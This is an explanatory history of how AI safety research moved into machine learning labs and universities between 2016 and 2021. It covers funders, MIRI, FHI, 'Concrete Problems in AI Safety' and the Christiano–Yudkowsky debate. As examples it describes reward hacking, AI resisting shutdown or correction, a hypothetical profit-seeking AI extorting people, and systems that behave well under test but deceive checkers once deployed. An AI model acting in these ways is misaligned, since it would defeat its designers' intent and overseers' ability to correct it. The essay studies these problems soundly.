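# How AI safety research moved into machine learning labs and universities, 2016–2021

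## Where AI safety research was done before 2016

Technical AI safety researchers try to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Their work is distinct from AI policy and AI ethics, though in the early years the same few institutions often did all three. In 2015 most research on the long-term risks of AI came from a handful of small nonprofits and institutes that relied largely on donations and produced mainly mathematics and philosophy. By the end of 2021 much of it came from company labs, university machine learning groups and nonprofits that ran experiments on neural networks.

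### Machine learning and the alignment problem

In machine learning, a programmer writes a procedure that adjusts a program until it does well on examples, instead of writing out the rules for the task. The program being adjusted is often a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units. Each connection between units has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error. "Deep learning" is machine learning with networks of many layers, and by 2015 it was behind much of the field's recent progress. A trained network can work very well even though nobody can tell from its weights how it does so.

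Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning for tasks that involve acting. The system, usually called an agent, tries actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. An agent learning an Atari game gets the game's score as its reward, and nobody tells it which moves are good.

But someone has to choose the reward, and it is only a stand-in for what the designer wants. A capable agent may increase its reward in ways the designer would never have accepted. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend.

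The best-known argument that a machine with a badly specified goal could cause a catastrophe is in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Open Philanthropy, then a grantmaker new to the subject, summarised the argument in 2015 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Machines may at some point match people at most intellectual tasks, and could then quickly become far more intelligent than people. If such a machine had a badly specified goal, it would pursue that goal very effectively, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, including resources that people need to live. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that manages a factory, has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. Nobody expected that particular accident, but the example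 is meant to show that a machine could do harm just by pursuing the goal it has, without being malicious or misunderstanding what people want.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, had voiced similar worries. Open Philanthropy called the argument highly speculative and listed ways it might fail. The danger seems to require an AI that plans and acts across many domains, and narrower tools might change the world first. A system with a bad goal might also tamper with its own reward signal without harming anyone. Open Philanthropy still thought the stakes justified preparing, partly because machine learning had made much more progress on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring appropriate goals.

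### Three small institutions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent nonprofit in Berkeley, was the organisation most wholly devoted to the problem. It grew from three researchers to six during 2015, according to Malo Bourgon's *2015 in review* (2016). It received $1,584,109 in contributions that year, up 28%. Much of this came from individual donors. The largest new gift was $219,000 from an anonymous donor, and 175 donors gave in December alone, according to MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016).

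MIRI's main programme was agent foundations, mathematical work on idealised reasoning and decision-making that does not depend on how current AI systems are built. One of its problems was logical uncertainty, which concerns what probabilities a program should assign to mathematical facts it has not yet worked out. Ordinary probability theory deals well with uncertainty about the world, such as tomorrow's weather, but it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real computer does. For example, the billionth digit of π follows from the definition of π, but a program that has not calculated it can only guess.

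Two requirements seem obvious for a program that assigns probabilities to digits. Its probabilities for "the digit is 3" and "the digit is 7" should not add up to more than 1, since the two statements cannot both be true. After seeing a great many digits, it should also come to expect 3 and 8 equally often, even without proof that they are equally common. Malo Bourgon reported that MIRI's researchers had found an algorithm for each requirement, but that the two algorithms seemed incompatible. The next task was to find a single procedure that met both requirements.

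MIRI's work on logical uncertainty was indirectly connected to safety. MIRI also wanted to design "corrigible" agents, which do not resist when their programmers try to correct them, but it made no big breakthrough on this in 2015. Bourgon suggested that a better theory of logical uncertainty might have to come first. In a grant proposal that year, included in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, MIRI's researchers defended developing theory this early by comparing it to the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the rocket equation in 1903, long before anyone could build the rockets it would apply to. The comparison supports this approach only if the machines eventually built resemble the idealised ones. Paul Christiano later used the name "prosaic alignment" for work on the opposite assumption, that advanced AI will come from methods like today's machine learning.

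Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with researchers from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its members, Sandberg (2024) describes early years with only three salaried researchers besides the director, who sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills. FHI first focused on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a major focus from about 2010, when the AI chapter of Bostrom's planned book on existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. FHI hired its technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Its budget was about £700,000 in 2013 and, according to Open Philanthropy (2017), around £1 million a year by early 2017. MIRI and FHI together therefore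 ran on about $3 million in 2015, and FHI spent part of its share on subjects other than AI.

In July 2015, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge won a joint grant of £1 million. The University of Oxford announced in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that the money would make FHI the world's largest research institute working on smarter-than-human AI.

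The grant came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston organisation founded in 2014. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, led it, and volunteers did almost all its work. FLI brought people together and funded research, but did little research of its own. Research grants made up 89% of the $2.9 million it spent in 2015, according to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016).

### The 2015 grants

FLI began the year with a three-day conference in Puerto Rico, where 79 participants discussed the future of AI. An open letter after the conference called for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and more than 8,600 people signed it. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, then gave FLI $10 million for a research programme. About 300 researchers and groups applied to the first round, asking for about $100 million in total. On 1 July FLI announced 37 grants.

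The Future of Life Institute (FLI) said at the time that the grant round totaled $7.1 million. The individual awards in its annual report add up to $6.7 million, and FLI now gives the total as $6.5 million. Most of the money came from Musk, whose contribution to the round was capped at $6 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

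Academics received 30 of the 37 grants and about 89% of the money, according to the affiliations FLI listed. That share includes $1.5 million to Bostrom, an Oxford professor, for a strategic research centre. The award went to a university, but to people who already worked on the subject. If it is counted with the existing safety organisations instead, the academic share falls to about 66%. Affiliations can also be misleading for smaller grants, since MIRI administered a $36,750 grant that FLI listed under Cambridge.

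Open Philanthropy described FLI's grant round as the first set of grants explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. The largest project grant, $342,727, went to Russell for work on value alignment. Percy Liang at Stanford received $255,160 to study how machine learning systems could detect their own failures, and Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon received $200,000 to make AI systems explain their decisions. MIRI received $250,000 for its own research agenda. FLI defined the subject broadly and also funded projects on autonomous weapons, the economics of automation and the stability of financial markets, so the round's total overstates how much went to technical safety research.

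The list also contains surprisingly little deep learning. Only one of the 37 titles mentions a deep network, and it belongs to Fuxin Li's project at Georgia Tech on predicting when such a network will be wrong. Open Philanthropy thought the terms of the competition might partly explain this. FLI advised finalists that bids under $100,000 stood a better chance, and it capped overheads, the share of a grant that a university takes for its running costs, at 15%. A long application may not have been worth the trouble for a well-funded lab, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds.

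A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy reviewed their results. FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Many of the projects had an average budget of around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with one's money and career. These recipients would quite possibly have done similar work anyway. The reviewers had also grown more worried that some proposals were safety research in name only, and that the researchers were doing what they would have done without the grants. It is hard to know how common this was, because the reviewers named no projects and relabelled work also adds to the paper count.

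### Why most machine learning researchers kept away

Many AI researchers stayed out of safety research because they did not believe the case for it. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reported that many prominent AI researchers found his basic views implausible, or a distraction from the benefits and moral problems that AI would bring sooner. It noted that the AI of the day could "barely guide robots to open doors". In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni made a similar case, based on a survey of his colleagues, in an article headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". A reply in MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that Etzioni had discussed when experts expected human-level AI but had not addressed the reasoning that made Bostrom's book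 influential.

Open Philanthropy talked to senior computer scientists and looked for sophisticated arguments that the risk from AI was not worth preparing for, but found the available arguments largely unconvincing. Many critics attacked the idea of a conscious machine with hostile feelings, which neither Bostrom nor Russell had described. The sceptics had a better argument about timing. If the danger was decades away, later researchers who understood the actual machines would be better placed to deal with it, and early work might be redundant. Open Philanthropy accepted this point, but answered that many researchers in one survey gave a 10% chance that machines able to do most human jobs would exist within ten years, and that a research field takes a long time to build.

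It was also unclear what a machine learning researcher could do about the problem. MIRI's papers used formal logic and philosophy that few people in the field worked with, and they described machines that nobody was building. Some who shared MIRI's concern disliked its method. The Swiss AI lab IDSIA won a $196,650 grant in the FLI round for a proposal led by Bas Steunebrink. The lab argued that mathematical proofs about self-improving machines ran into paradoxes and needed unrealistic assumptions, "thus not proving much at all", and wanted to test such systems as they learned from experience.

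The signatories of the open letter included heads of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. But the letter asked for research on making AI robust and beneficial, which hardly anyone opposes, and Open Philanthropy could not tell how many signatories thought that losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth studying. The professors funded by FLI often described their projects in terms of ordinary engineering problems, which a researcher could work on without having any view about superintelligence. In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), Veloso spoke of making robotic systems more transparent. Tom Dietterich, then president of the main American AI society, wanted AI systems to behave cautiously when they met something their designers had not anticipated.

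The leading AI companies already had some contact with people worried about AI's risks. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the new London company DeepMind, spoke at FHI's first conference on AI in January 2011. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's founders signed the open letter the following year. In December 2015 a group that included Musk and the investor Sam Altman announced OpenAI, a nonprofit AI lab in San Francisco. Its backers pledged $1 billion, about 140 times what FLI had just awarded to the whole AI safety field.

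## Safety problems restated in machine learning terms, 2016

In June 2016, six researchers published a list of safety problems that machine learning groups could run experiments on. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at UC Berkeley, where a grant from FLI's 2015 round supported him. None of them listed a dedicated safety institute as an affiliation.

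In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discussed accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of real AI systems. They thought they could do this without invoking superintelligent machines, which often made discussion speculative and imprecise. In their account, a designer can choose the wrong objective, or know the right one but find it impractical to check often. A system with the right objective can also do damage while it is learning, or in conditions its training did not cover.

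### The five problems

The paper's main example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office. If the robot earns reward only for cleaning, it has no reason to go around a vase in its way. This is the problem of negative side effects. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but cannot list everything else in the building that the robot should leave alone.

Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing an agent for any change to its environment. The simplest penalty grows with d(s_i, s_0), the distance between the world's present state, s_i, and its starting state, s_0. But an agent with this penalty would also try to stop people from changing anything. A better version compares the future that results from the agent's actions with the future if it stood still, though standing still can also do harm if the agent is carrying a heavy box. They proposed a test in a toy world, where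 an agent has to move a block past vases in a new random layout each time, to see whether the agent would learn from a general penalty to avoid the vases without being told to.

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn the reward by closing its eyes. If the designer measures cleaning by the amount of bleach used, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. In an earlier hardware experiment, an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues argued that such cases have general causes beyond careless design, such as rewards that depend on what an agent can observe. Their proposed experiment built on the "delusion box", a device in earlier theoretical work that lets an agent distort its own perceptions.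 Researchers would build simulated worlds in which such opportunities arise naturally and look for training methods that keep the agent working on the real task.

The third problem, scalable oversight, arises because good feedback takes too long to give on every training example. The best judge of the robot's work might be a person who spends hours inspecting the office. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can only occasionally ask whether something belongs to anyone. Amodei and colleagues suggested training agents that see their reward only some of the time. They proposed starting with a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, showing the agent its reward on a random 10% of attempts, and checking whether it still learned nearly as fast. Atari games would come next, and then tasks in which a person supplies the reward directly. OpenAI and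 DeepMind soon took up this last idea as learning from human preferences.

Safe exploration concerns the actions an agent tries in order to learn. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but this approach works only if few things can go wrong and the engineers can foresee them. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called for a varied set of toy environments with dangers that a careful agent could predict.

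The fifth problem is distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. A robot that has learned to clean factory floors may bring harsh chemicals into an office or try to wash a pet with soap. Its mistakes are worse if it is confident about them. Some of the paper's authors had seen in their own work that speech recognition systems trained on clear recordings did badly on noisy ones and often remained very confident. The paper proposed training a speech system on a standard dataset and testing whether its confidence matched its accuracy on noisy and accented speech.

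Researchers had already written extensively about safe exploration and distributional shift, and the paper reported no experiments of its own. Its contribution was to connect this work to less studied problems and to suggest first experiments, many on standard test tasks. Like many of FLI's projects, these experiments required no view about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues noted that learning from scarce rewards would probably be useful for reinforcement learning in general. That made the work easier to justify in a company lab, but it also meant some of it was capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful whatever its effect on safety.

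Textbooks and reviews kept repeating the problems on the list for the next eight years. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the paper a landmark and described a later method that avoids some side effects by treating the designer's reward as incomplete. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the cleaning robot to explain accident risks. This shows that the list was useful for organising research, but also that nobody has fully solved the problems.

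### Critics in machine learning

Some machine learning researchers thought worries about advanced AI were premature or came from the wrong people. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor, complained in *review of superintelligence* (2016) that people quoted Bostrom "as gospel" on a field he had no background in. Lawrence did engage with Bostrom's book at length, and he noted in *machine learning futures 6* (2016) that FHI had invited him to give a seminar. *Will There Be Superintelligence and Would It Hate Us?*, a review in AI Magazine, dismissed superintelligence as an "unsubstantiated hypothesis" closer to science fiction than to AI.

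These objections do little to undermine the five problems, because the problems already occurred in simple systems. Reinforcement learning agents, for example, were finding glitches that let them win video games. But a critic could accept all five as good engineering problems and still deny that work on them would help with far more capable machines. Amodei and colleagues thought such work would probably help with both short-term and long-term risks, but they did not argue this in detail.

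### Christiano's argument for prosaic alignment

Christiano made that argument in November 2016. By "prosaic AGI" he meant artificial general intelligence (a machine that can do what people can do) built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He thought aligning prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

His first premise was that people might build AGI this way, which he thought was more than 10% likely. Over the previous 30 years, learning algorithms with a lot of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against approaches that required programmers to understand how to think. His argument needed only a modest probability. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times more if powerful AI came within 15 years, and AI that came that soon was more likely to be prosaic. Other kinds of AGI would probably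 use many of the same techniques.

The second premise was that researchers could already study the problem. In 2016 a programmer could write a reinforcement learning program that might become superhuman with enough computing power, but nobody could write the code that would make it pursue human values. Christiano imagined a company run by such a program, with profit as its reward. The program might sell cheaper goods, but it might also extort people and manipulate governments. The company's shareholders would benefit only as long as they controlled the program's hardware and reward signal.

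Christiano argued against waiting until the form of advanced AI was known before working on alignment, which many people preferred. He said that most alignment proposals depended little on the missing details, such as the exact design of the network. He also put an upper limit on how much knowing the design would help. Suppose that every possible design needs a completely different alignment method, and that the most likely design has probability p. Researchers who work on that design have a chance p of doing useful work, so knowing the design in advance would make their work at most 1/p times as valuable, or four times if p is one quarter. The calculation assumes that a method developed on today's weak version of a design will work on the powerful version.

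Christiano's third premise was that researchers would learn something even if they failed. If alignment was easy, they should soon have a solution or at least a candidate, and if it was impossible for prosaic AGI, their attempt should help show why. People would then know that they could not catch up on safety after building AGI and would have to agree on limits beforehand. Strong evidence of this might persuade AI researchers to change course. The premise depends on researchers being able to recognise failure. A method that seems to work on weak systems but breaks on stronger ones would mislead them, and MIRI expected this kind of failure.

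### MIRI's machine learning agenda

MIRI had started to work on the same possibility before Christiano's essay appeared. In May, MIRI (2016) announced that half of its research team would spend at least a year studying what to do if methods like those in use at the time led to AGI, while the other half would continue with agent foundations. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out eight problems, four of which resemble problems on the cleaning robot's list.

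| MIRI's problem | What a good system would do | Closest of the five problems |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Ask for help with a tank in sunshine if it has seen tanks only on cloudy days | Distributional shift |
| Robust human imitation | Answer questions as a person would | None |
| Informed oversight | Write a story and report whether it copied any of it | Scalable oversight |
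| Environmental goals | Put a strawberry in the room instead of fooling its own sensors | Reward hacking |
| Conservative concepts | Make normal burritos, even if tiny ones are cheaper | None |
| Impact measures | Build a house without tearing down the neighbours' for materials | Negative side effects |
| Mild optimisation | Stop once it has done the task well enough | None |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Have no motive to prevent its own shutdown | None |

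MIRI discussed the problems on the two lists with Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, and thanked them for it. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explained how the two groups' priorities differed. Amodei's group started with the long-term problems that applied most directly to current systems, because these were easiest to connect to existing research. In their agent foundations work, MIRI's researchers started with the least understood problems, because these probably needed the most work and could most change their overall understanding. MIRI's new agenda fell between these two approaches.

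In a strategy update that August, MIRI (2016) expected "modest progress" on the agenda, but progress fell short of that. Jessica Taylor, who led the work, had stopped working on it by 2017, mostly because the problems were so hard. Taylor preferred theory to experiments, but most of the problems had no clear mathematical standard for a solution. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether experiments on the same problems would have gone better.

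### Why MIRI distrusted trained systems

MIRI's earlier plan, the 2014 *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, almost directly contradicts Christiano's second premise. It describes most alignment work as "difficult if not impossible" to begin without working designs for smarter-than-human systems, so MIRI looked for theory that would apply to almost any advanced AI. MIRI hoped that a theory of reliable reasoning would allow much stronger guarantees about a machine's behaviour than anyone could give for neural networks, whose workings were poorly understood.

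Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, objected that gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, rewards a system for its results without determining what goals it will have. He compared it with natural selection, which favoured human ancestors who spread more copies of their genes. Humans became generally intelligent, but with hundreds of other goals and no explicit goal of spreading their genes. He expected the same mismatch in any general intelligence produced by the methods of the time.

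Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, added the problem of checking an AI's work. If developers train an AI to write a program that solves Rubik's Cubes, they can easily test whether the program solves them. It is much harder to show that the program does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to send radio signals. A team that does not care about safety can train on the easy test and continue, while a careful team has to solve new problems first. Yudkowsky thought difficulties like this could easily add two years to a careful project.

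The essay *context disaster* considers an AI that behaves well in development and badly once it is acting in the world, and asks how surprised people should be, on a scale of 1 to 10. Those who expect alignment to be difficult would answer about 1, meaning hardly surprised. If such a change is likely, good behaviour in a weaker system would be poor evidence about a stronger one.

Christiano accepted many of these difficulties but thought the comparison with evolution proved little, because evolution involved no effort to control what its creatures wanted. Human trainers could test an AI in situations where the intended goal and other possible goals led to different actions, and could try to read its plans. They could also use an AI almost as capable as the new one to supervise its training. He thought people might even be able to breed very intelligent animals for docility with existing methods.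 In reply to Yudkowsky, he added that agent foundations faced most of the same difficulties and that working on it looked like "procrastinating on the key difficulties".

Evolution shows that optimisation for one thing can produce a mind that wants other things. But it is a single case with no supervisor, so it cannot show how often this would happen when people are trying to prevent it. Christiano's answer, however, depends on supervisors who can detect bad aims in a system more capable than they are, and in 2018 nobody had shown how to do that.

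### What each side expected to see

If Christiano was right, work on current methods would steadily produce either usable alignment techniques or clear reasons why some approach could not work. Supervision would keep up as AI systems improved, because people could use each generation to help oversee the next. Safety would also have to add little overhead, because Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would make an approach almost hopeless, since less careful developers would overtake it. He proposed finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results and running the experiments. If someone convinced him that either informed oversight or reliable training was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

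Yudkowsky expected techniques that worked on weak systems to fail as AI approached general intelligence. He also expected human inspection to miss harmful properties and careful projects to fall behind careless ones. He would take Christiano's plan more seriously if imperfect imitations of good people reliably stayed good, and if large groups of them could do difficult work without losing control of what the group was doing. The resulting slowdown would also have to be closer to 20-fold than to a million-fold. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, expected in 2017 that a safety-conscious team would most likely fail in a visible way. It would either be unable to build AGI, or see that its system was misaligned and be unable to fix it in a reasonable time.

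Both sides could explain a weak AI system that behaved well. Two better tests are whether a supervision method that works on one generation of models still works on a much more capable one, and whether researchers who look inside a well-behaved model find aims that its behaviour did not reveal. Even a long run of successes could not fully rule out Yudkowsky's view, because he expected the decisive failures to come from systems smart enough to deceive the people checking them.

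## Why Open Philanthropy chose to fund safety research within machine learning, 2016

Open Philanthropy had to choose between these approaches in 2016, long before anyone could run such tests. It was then a joint project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for most of its grants. It now operates as Coefficient Giving. In May 2016 its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, announced that risks from advanced AI would be a major priority and would get more senior staff time than any other cause. Over the next year and a half Open Philanthropy funded MIRI, but it focused mainly on getting machine learning researchers to work on safety.

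### Karnofsky's case for the cause

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such an AI might develop an equally important technology by doing everything human scientists would do. It might do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, at about the cost of a human worker. Or it might cause the change directly, for example as a vastly more powerful form of surveillance. The term is broader than AGI, since an AI could have this much effect while lacking many human abilities.

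Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called this estimate moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. He gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers because respondents seemed to answer without much thought.

Karnofsky relied on Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, who advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They and three other early-career researchers listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI systems could not. The list did not look especially long. Extensions of deep learning might solve many of the problems, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Progress had also been fast. On a standard image recognition test, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6%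 in 2015, while a trained person's error rate was 5.1%. Karnofsky thought that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough for transformative AI. For comparison, he gave at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy judged causes by their importance, their neglectedness and their tractability (whether more work on them would achieve much). In Open Philanthropy's fuller case for the cause, Karnofsky argued that it was important because someone could misuse transformative AI, or a system with a badly specified goal could accidentally cause a global catastrophe. He did not think such an accident very likely, because he expected people to take precautions, but he thought the possible damage was large enough to outweigh the low odds. The cause looked neglected because few organisations worked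 on it and their staff had little contact with mainstream machine learning. Musk, the main donor to FLI's grants, had turned his attention to OpenAI.

Karnofsky's main doubt had long been whether safety research was tractable. He used to think that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that early technical work would be wasted. This objection was weaker if transformative AI might be only 20 years away, and conversations with researchers had convinced him that there were useful problems to start on. When "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in June, he added a link to it.

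Karnofsky described a route to early transformative AI through deep learning, and the people who understood deep learning worked in universities and company labs. He wanted the top researchers there to take leading roles in safety, and feared that promoting research topics without their support would make people take the whole subject less seriously. Open Philanthropy therefore planned to fund academic centres, workshops, individual researchers and fellowships. Even if the early projects produced nothing useful, more people with the right skills would be thinking about the problem.

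### What changed his mind about MIRI's argument

In 2012 Karnofsky published a long case against funding MIRI, which he revisited in September 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. MIRI had assumed that advanced AI would be an "agent", which chooses and carries out actions by itself. Karnofsky thought it could instead be a "tool", which works out answers and leaves people to decide what to do with them. Almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's arguments, so he inferred that the experts had a strong counterargument they had not bothered to write down, and guessed that it was about tools and agents. MIRI's plans also seemed unrealistic to him, because its staff thought they might build AGI themselves, well ahead of everyone else.

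Over the next three years he failed to find the counterargument. After moving to San Francisco in 2013 he met people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that many of their colleagues had no concrete reasons to dismiss the subject, but were uninterested or feared looking unserious. When he skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release, it seemed to make much the same arguments that MIRI had made with little success, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead Russell agreed that the problem was real, and the published criticisms seemed weak. Reports from FLI's Puerto Rico conference confirmed his new view. No AI researcher he came across used the argument about tools, and deep learning had weakened it, since reinforcement learning might make agents easier to build than tools and trained networks were hard to inspect.

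Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had real expertise on the risks of advanced AI. This explains the lack of endorsements, but it also means that the lack of a counterargument proves little. If AI researchers had not thought about the question, they would not have known of a good objection even if one existed.

In early 2016 Open Philanthropy's staff tried to test their views by asking 35 machine learning researchers they did not know well for a conversation. They made a particular effort to find sceptics, and 25 researchers had agreed by May. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, and most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive. But most had spent little time on the subject, and a few prominent researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk. The conversations were therefore better evidence that machine learning researchers would tolerate safety work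 than that they were convinced by the case for it.

### The review of MIRI's papers

MIRI was an obvious candidate for a grant because it already worked on the problem full-time and could use more money. Its research was hard to judge, so Open Philanthropy organised a review of five results that MIRI considered noteworthy, having asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff to see what additional researchers might contribute. The reviewers were four technical advisors (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano), seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme and had once worked at FHI, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. All five results were in agent foundations, because MIRI had done very little work yet on its machine learning agenda.

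| Result | Subject | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Programs that reason about their own proofs | Impressive, but the advisors doubted that it mattered for safety |
| "Optimal Predictors" (draft) | Estimates for answers that are too costly to compute | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Probabilities that respect logical relationships | Mostly unimpressed |
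| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Learning from patterns when answers arrive late | Mostly unimpressed |
| Logical induction (unpublished) | Combining the two previous approaches | Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it |

The best-received paper dealt with software that updates itself only after checking a proof that the new version is acceptable. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. One advisor thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. This advisor expected advanced AI to rely on rules of thumb and to use logic only when it helped.

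"Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" each presented a MIRI algorithm for assigning probabilities to things like the digits of π, but the two algorithms were incompatible. One professor saw little use in "Inductive Coherence", partly because its algorithm would take an impractically long time to run. An outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results of "Asymptotic Convergence" in "a day or two". Another found gaps in its proofs, and MIRI then clarified the proofs.

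An advisor also questioned whether "Inductive Coherence" had anything to do with safety. Its guarantees describe what a system will eventually believe, given enough time to compute, so a system could satisfy them and still be certain of something false when it has to act. A system that misses many patterns could also be safe if it knows how uncertain it is. The advisor preferred research that started from a fault in a method people were using, such as double Q-learning, which corrects a common reinforcement learning algorithm that overestimates how well its actions will turn out.

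Open Philanthropy judged the work overall to be "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", about what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, the case Karnofsky most wanted to prepare for.

### Why MIRI still got $500,000

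Open Philanthropy's staff considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers. They decided against this because of the review, though they thought they could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. In August 2016 they settled on $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget.

Open Philanthropy's staff gave several reasons for giving MIRI any money at all. They might have misjudged its research, and few traditional funders would support it. MIRI drew technical people into the field, and its unusual pessimism could help it notice how standard approaches might fail. It had also written about the alignment problem in depth since 2001, when hardly anyone else was doing so. But the staff thought MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or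 afraid of being associated with it. This was a serious drawback because Open Philanthropy was trying to recruit those researchers.

MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. Its executive director, Soares (2016), agreed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was especially compelling alone. He saw their value in the conflict between them, which had led MIRI to logical induction, a method that combined the advantages of both. He thought the main disagreement was about how hard it would be to align a very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He was also more hopeful than the advisors that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people built first. He wrote that research like double Q-learning was worthwhile, but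 that machine learning researchers were well placed to do it without MIRI.

Soares had predicted a lukewarm reception before the reviews came in. He gave an 8% chance that an outside reviewer would rate "Asymptotic Convergence" as good. He was less accurate about the paper on self-checking proofs, which did best even though he gave it a 10% chance. He also wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the results of "Asymptotic Convergence" incorrect, and one reviewer nearly did.

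MIRI expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. Yudkowsky had written beforehand that the ideas that eventually mattered would probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would think they could have come up with those ideas too. He may have been right, but if so, a bad review is weak evidence about MIRI's research, and a funder has almost no way to tell whether that research is going well.

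### The larger grant of 2017

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as its previous grant. It had not planned to reassess MIRI in depth until 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) attributed the increase largely to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who had an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

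Open Philanthropy had never needed to believe that MIRI's research would probably work, only that it had a reasonable chance of turning out to be extremely valuable. An anonymous review by one well-qualified enthusiast made that more plausible, although a single review is weak evidence for such an increase and the technical advisors' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical.

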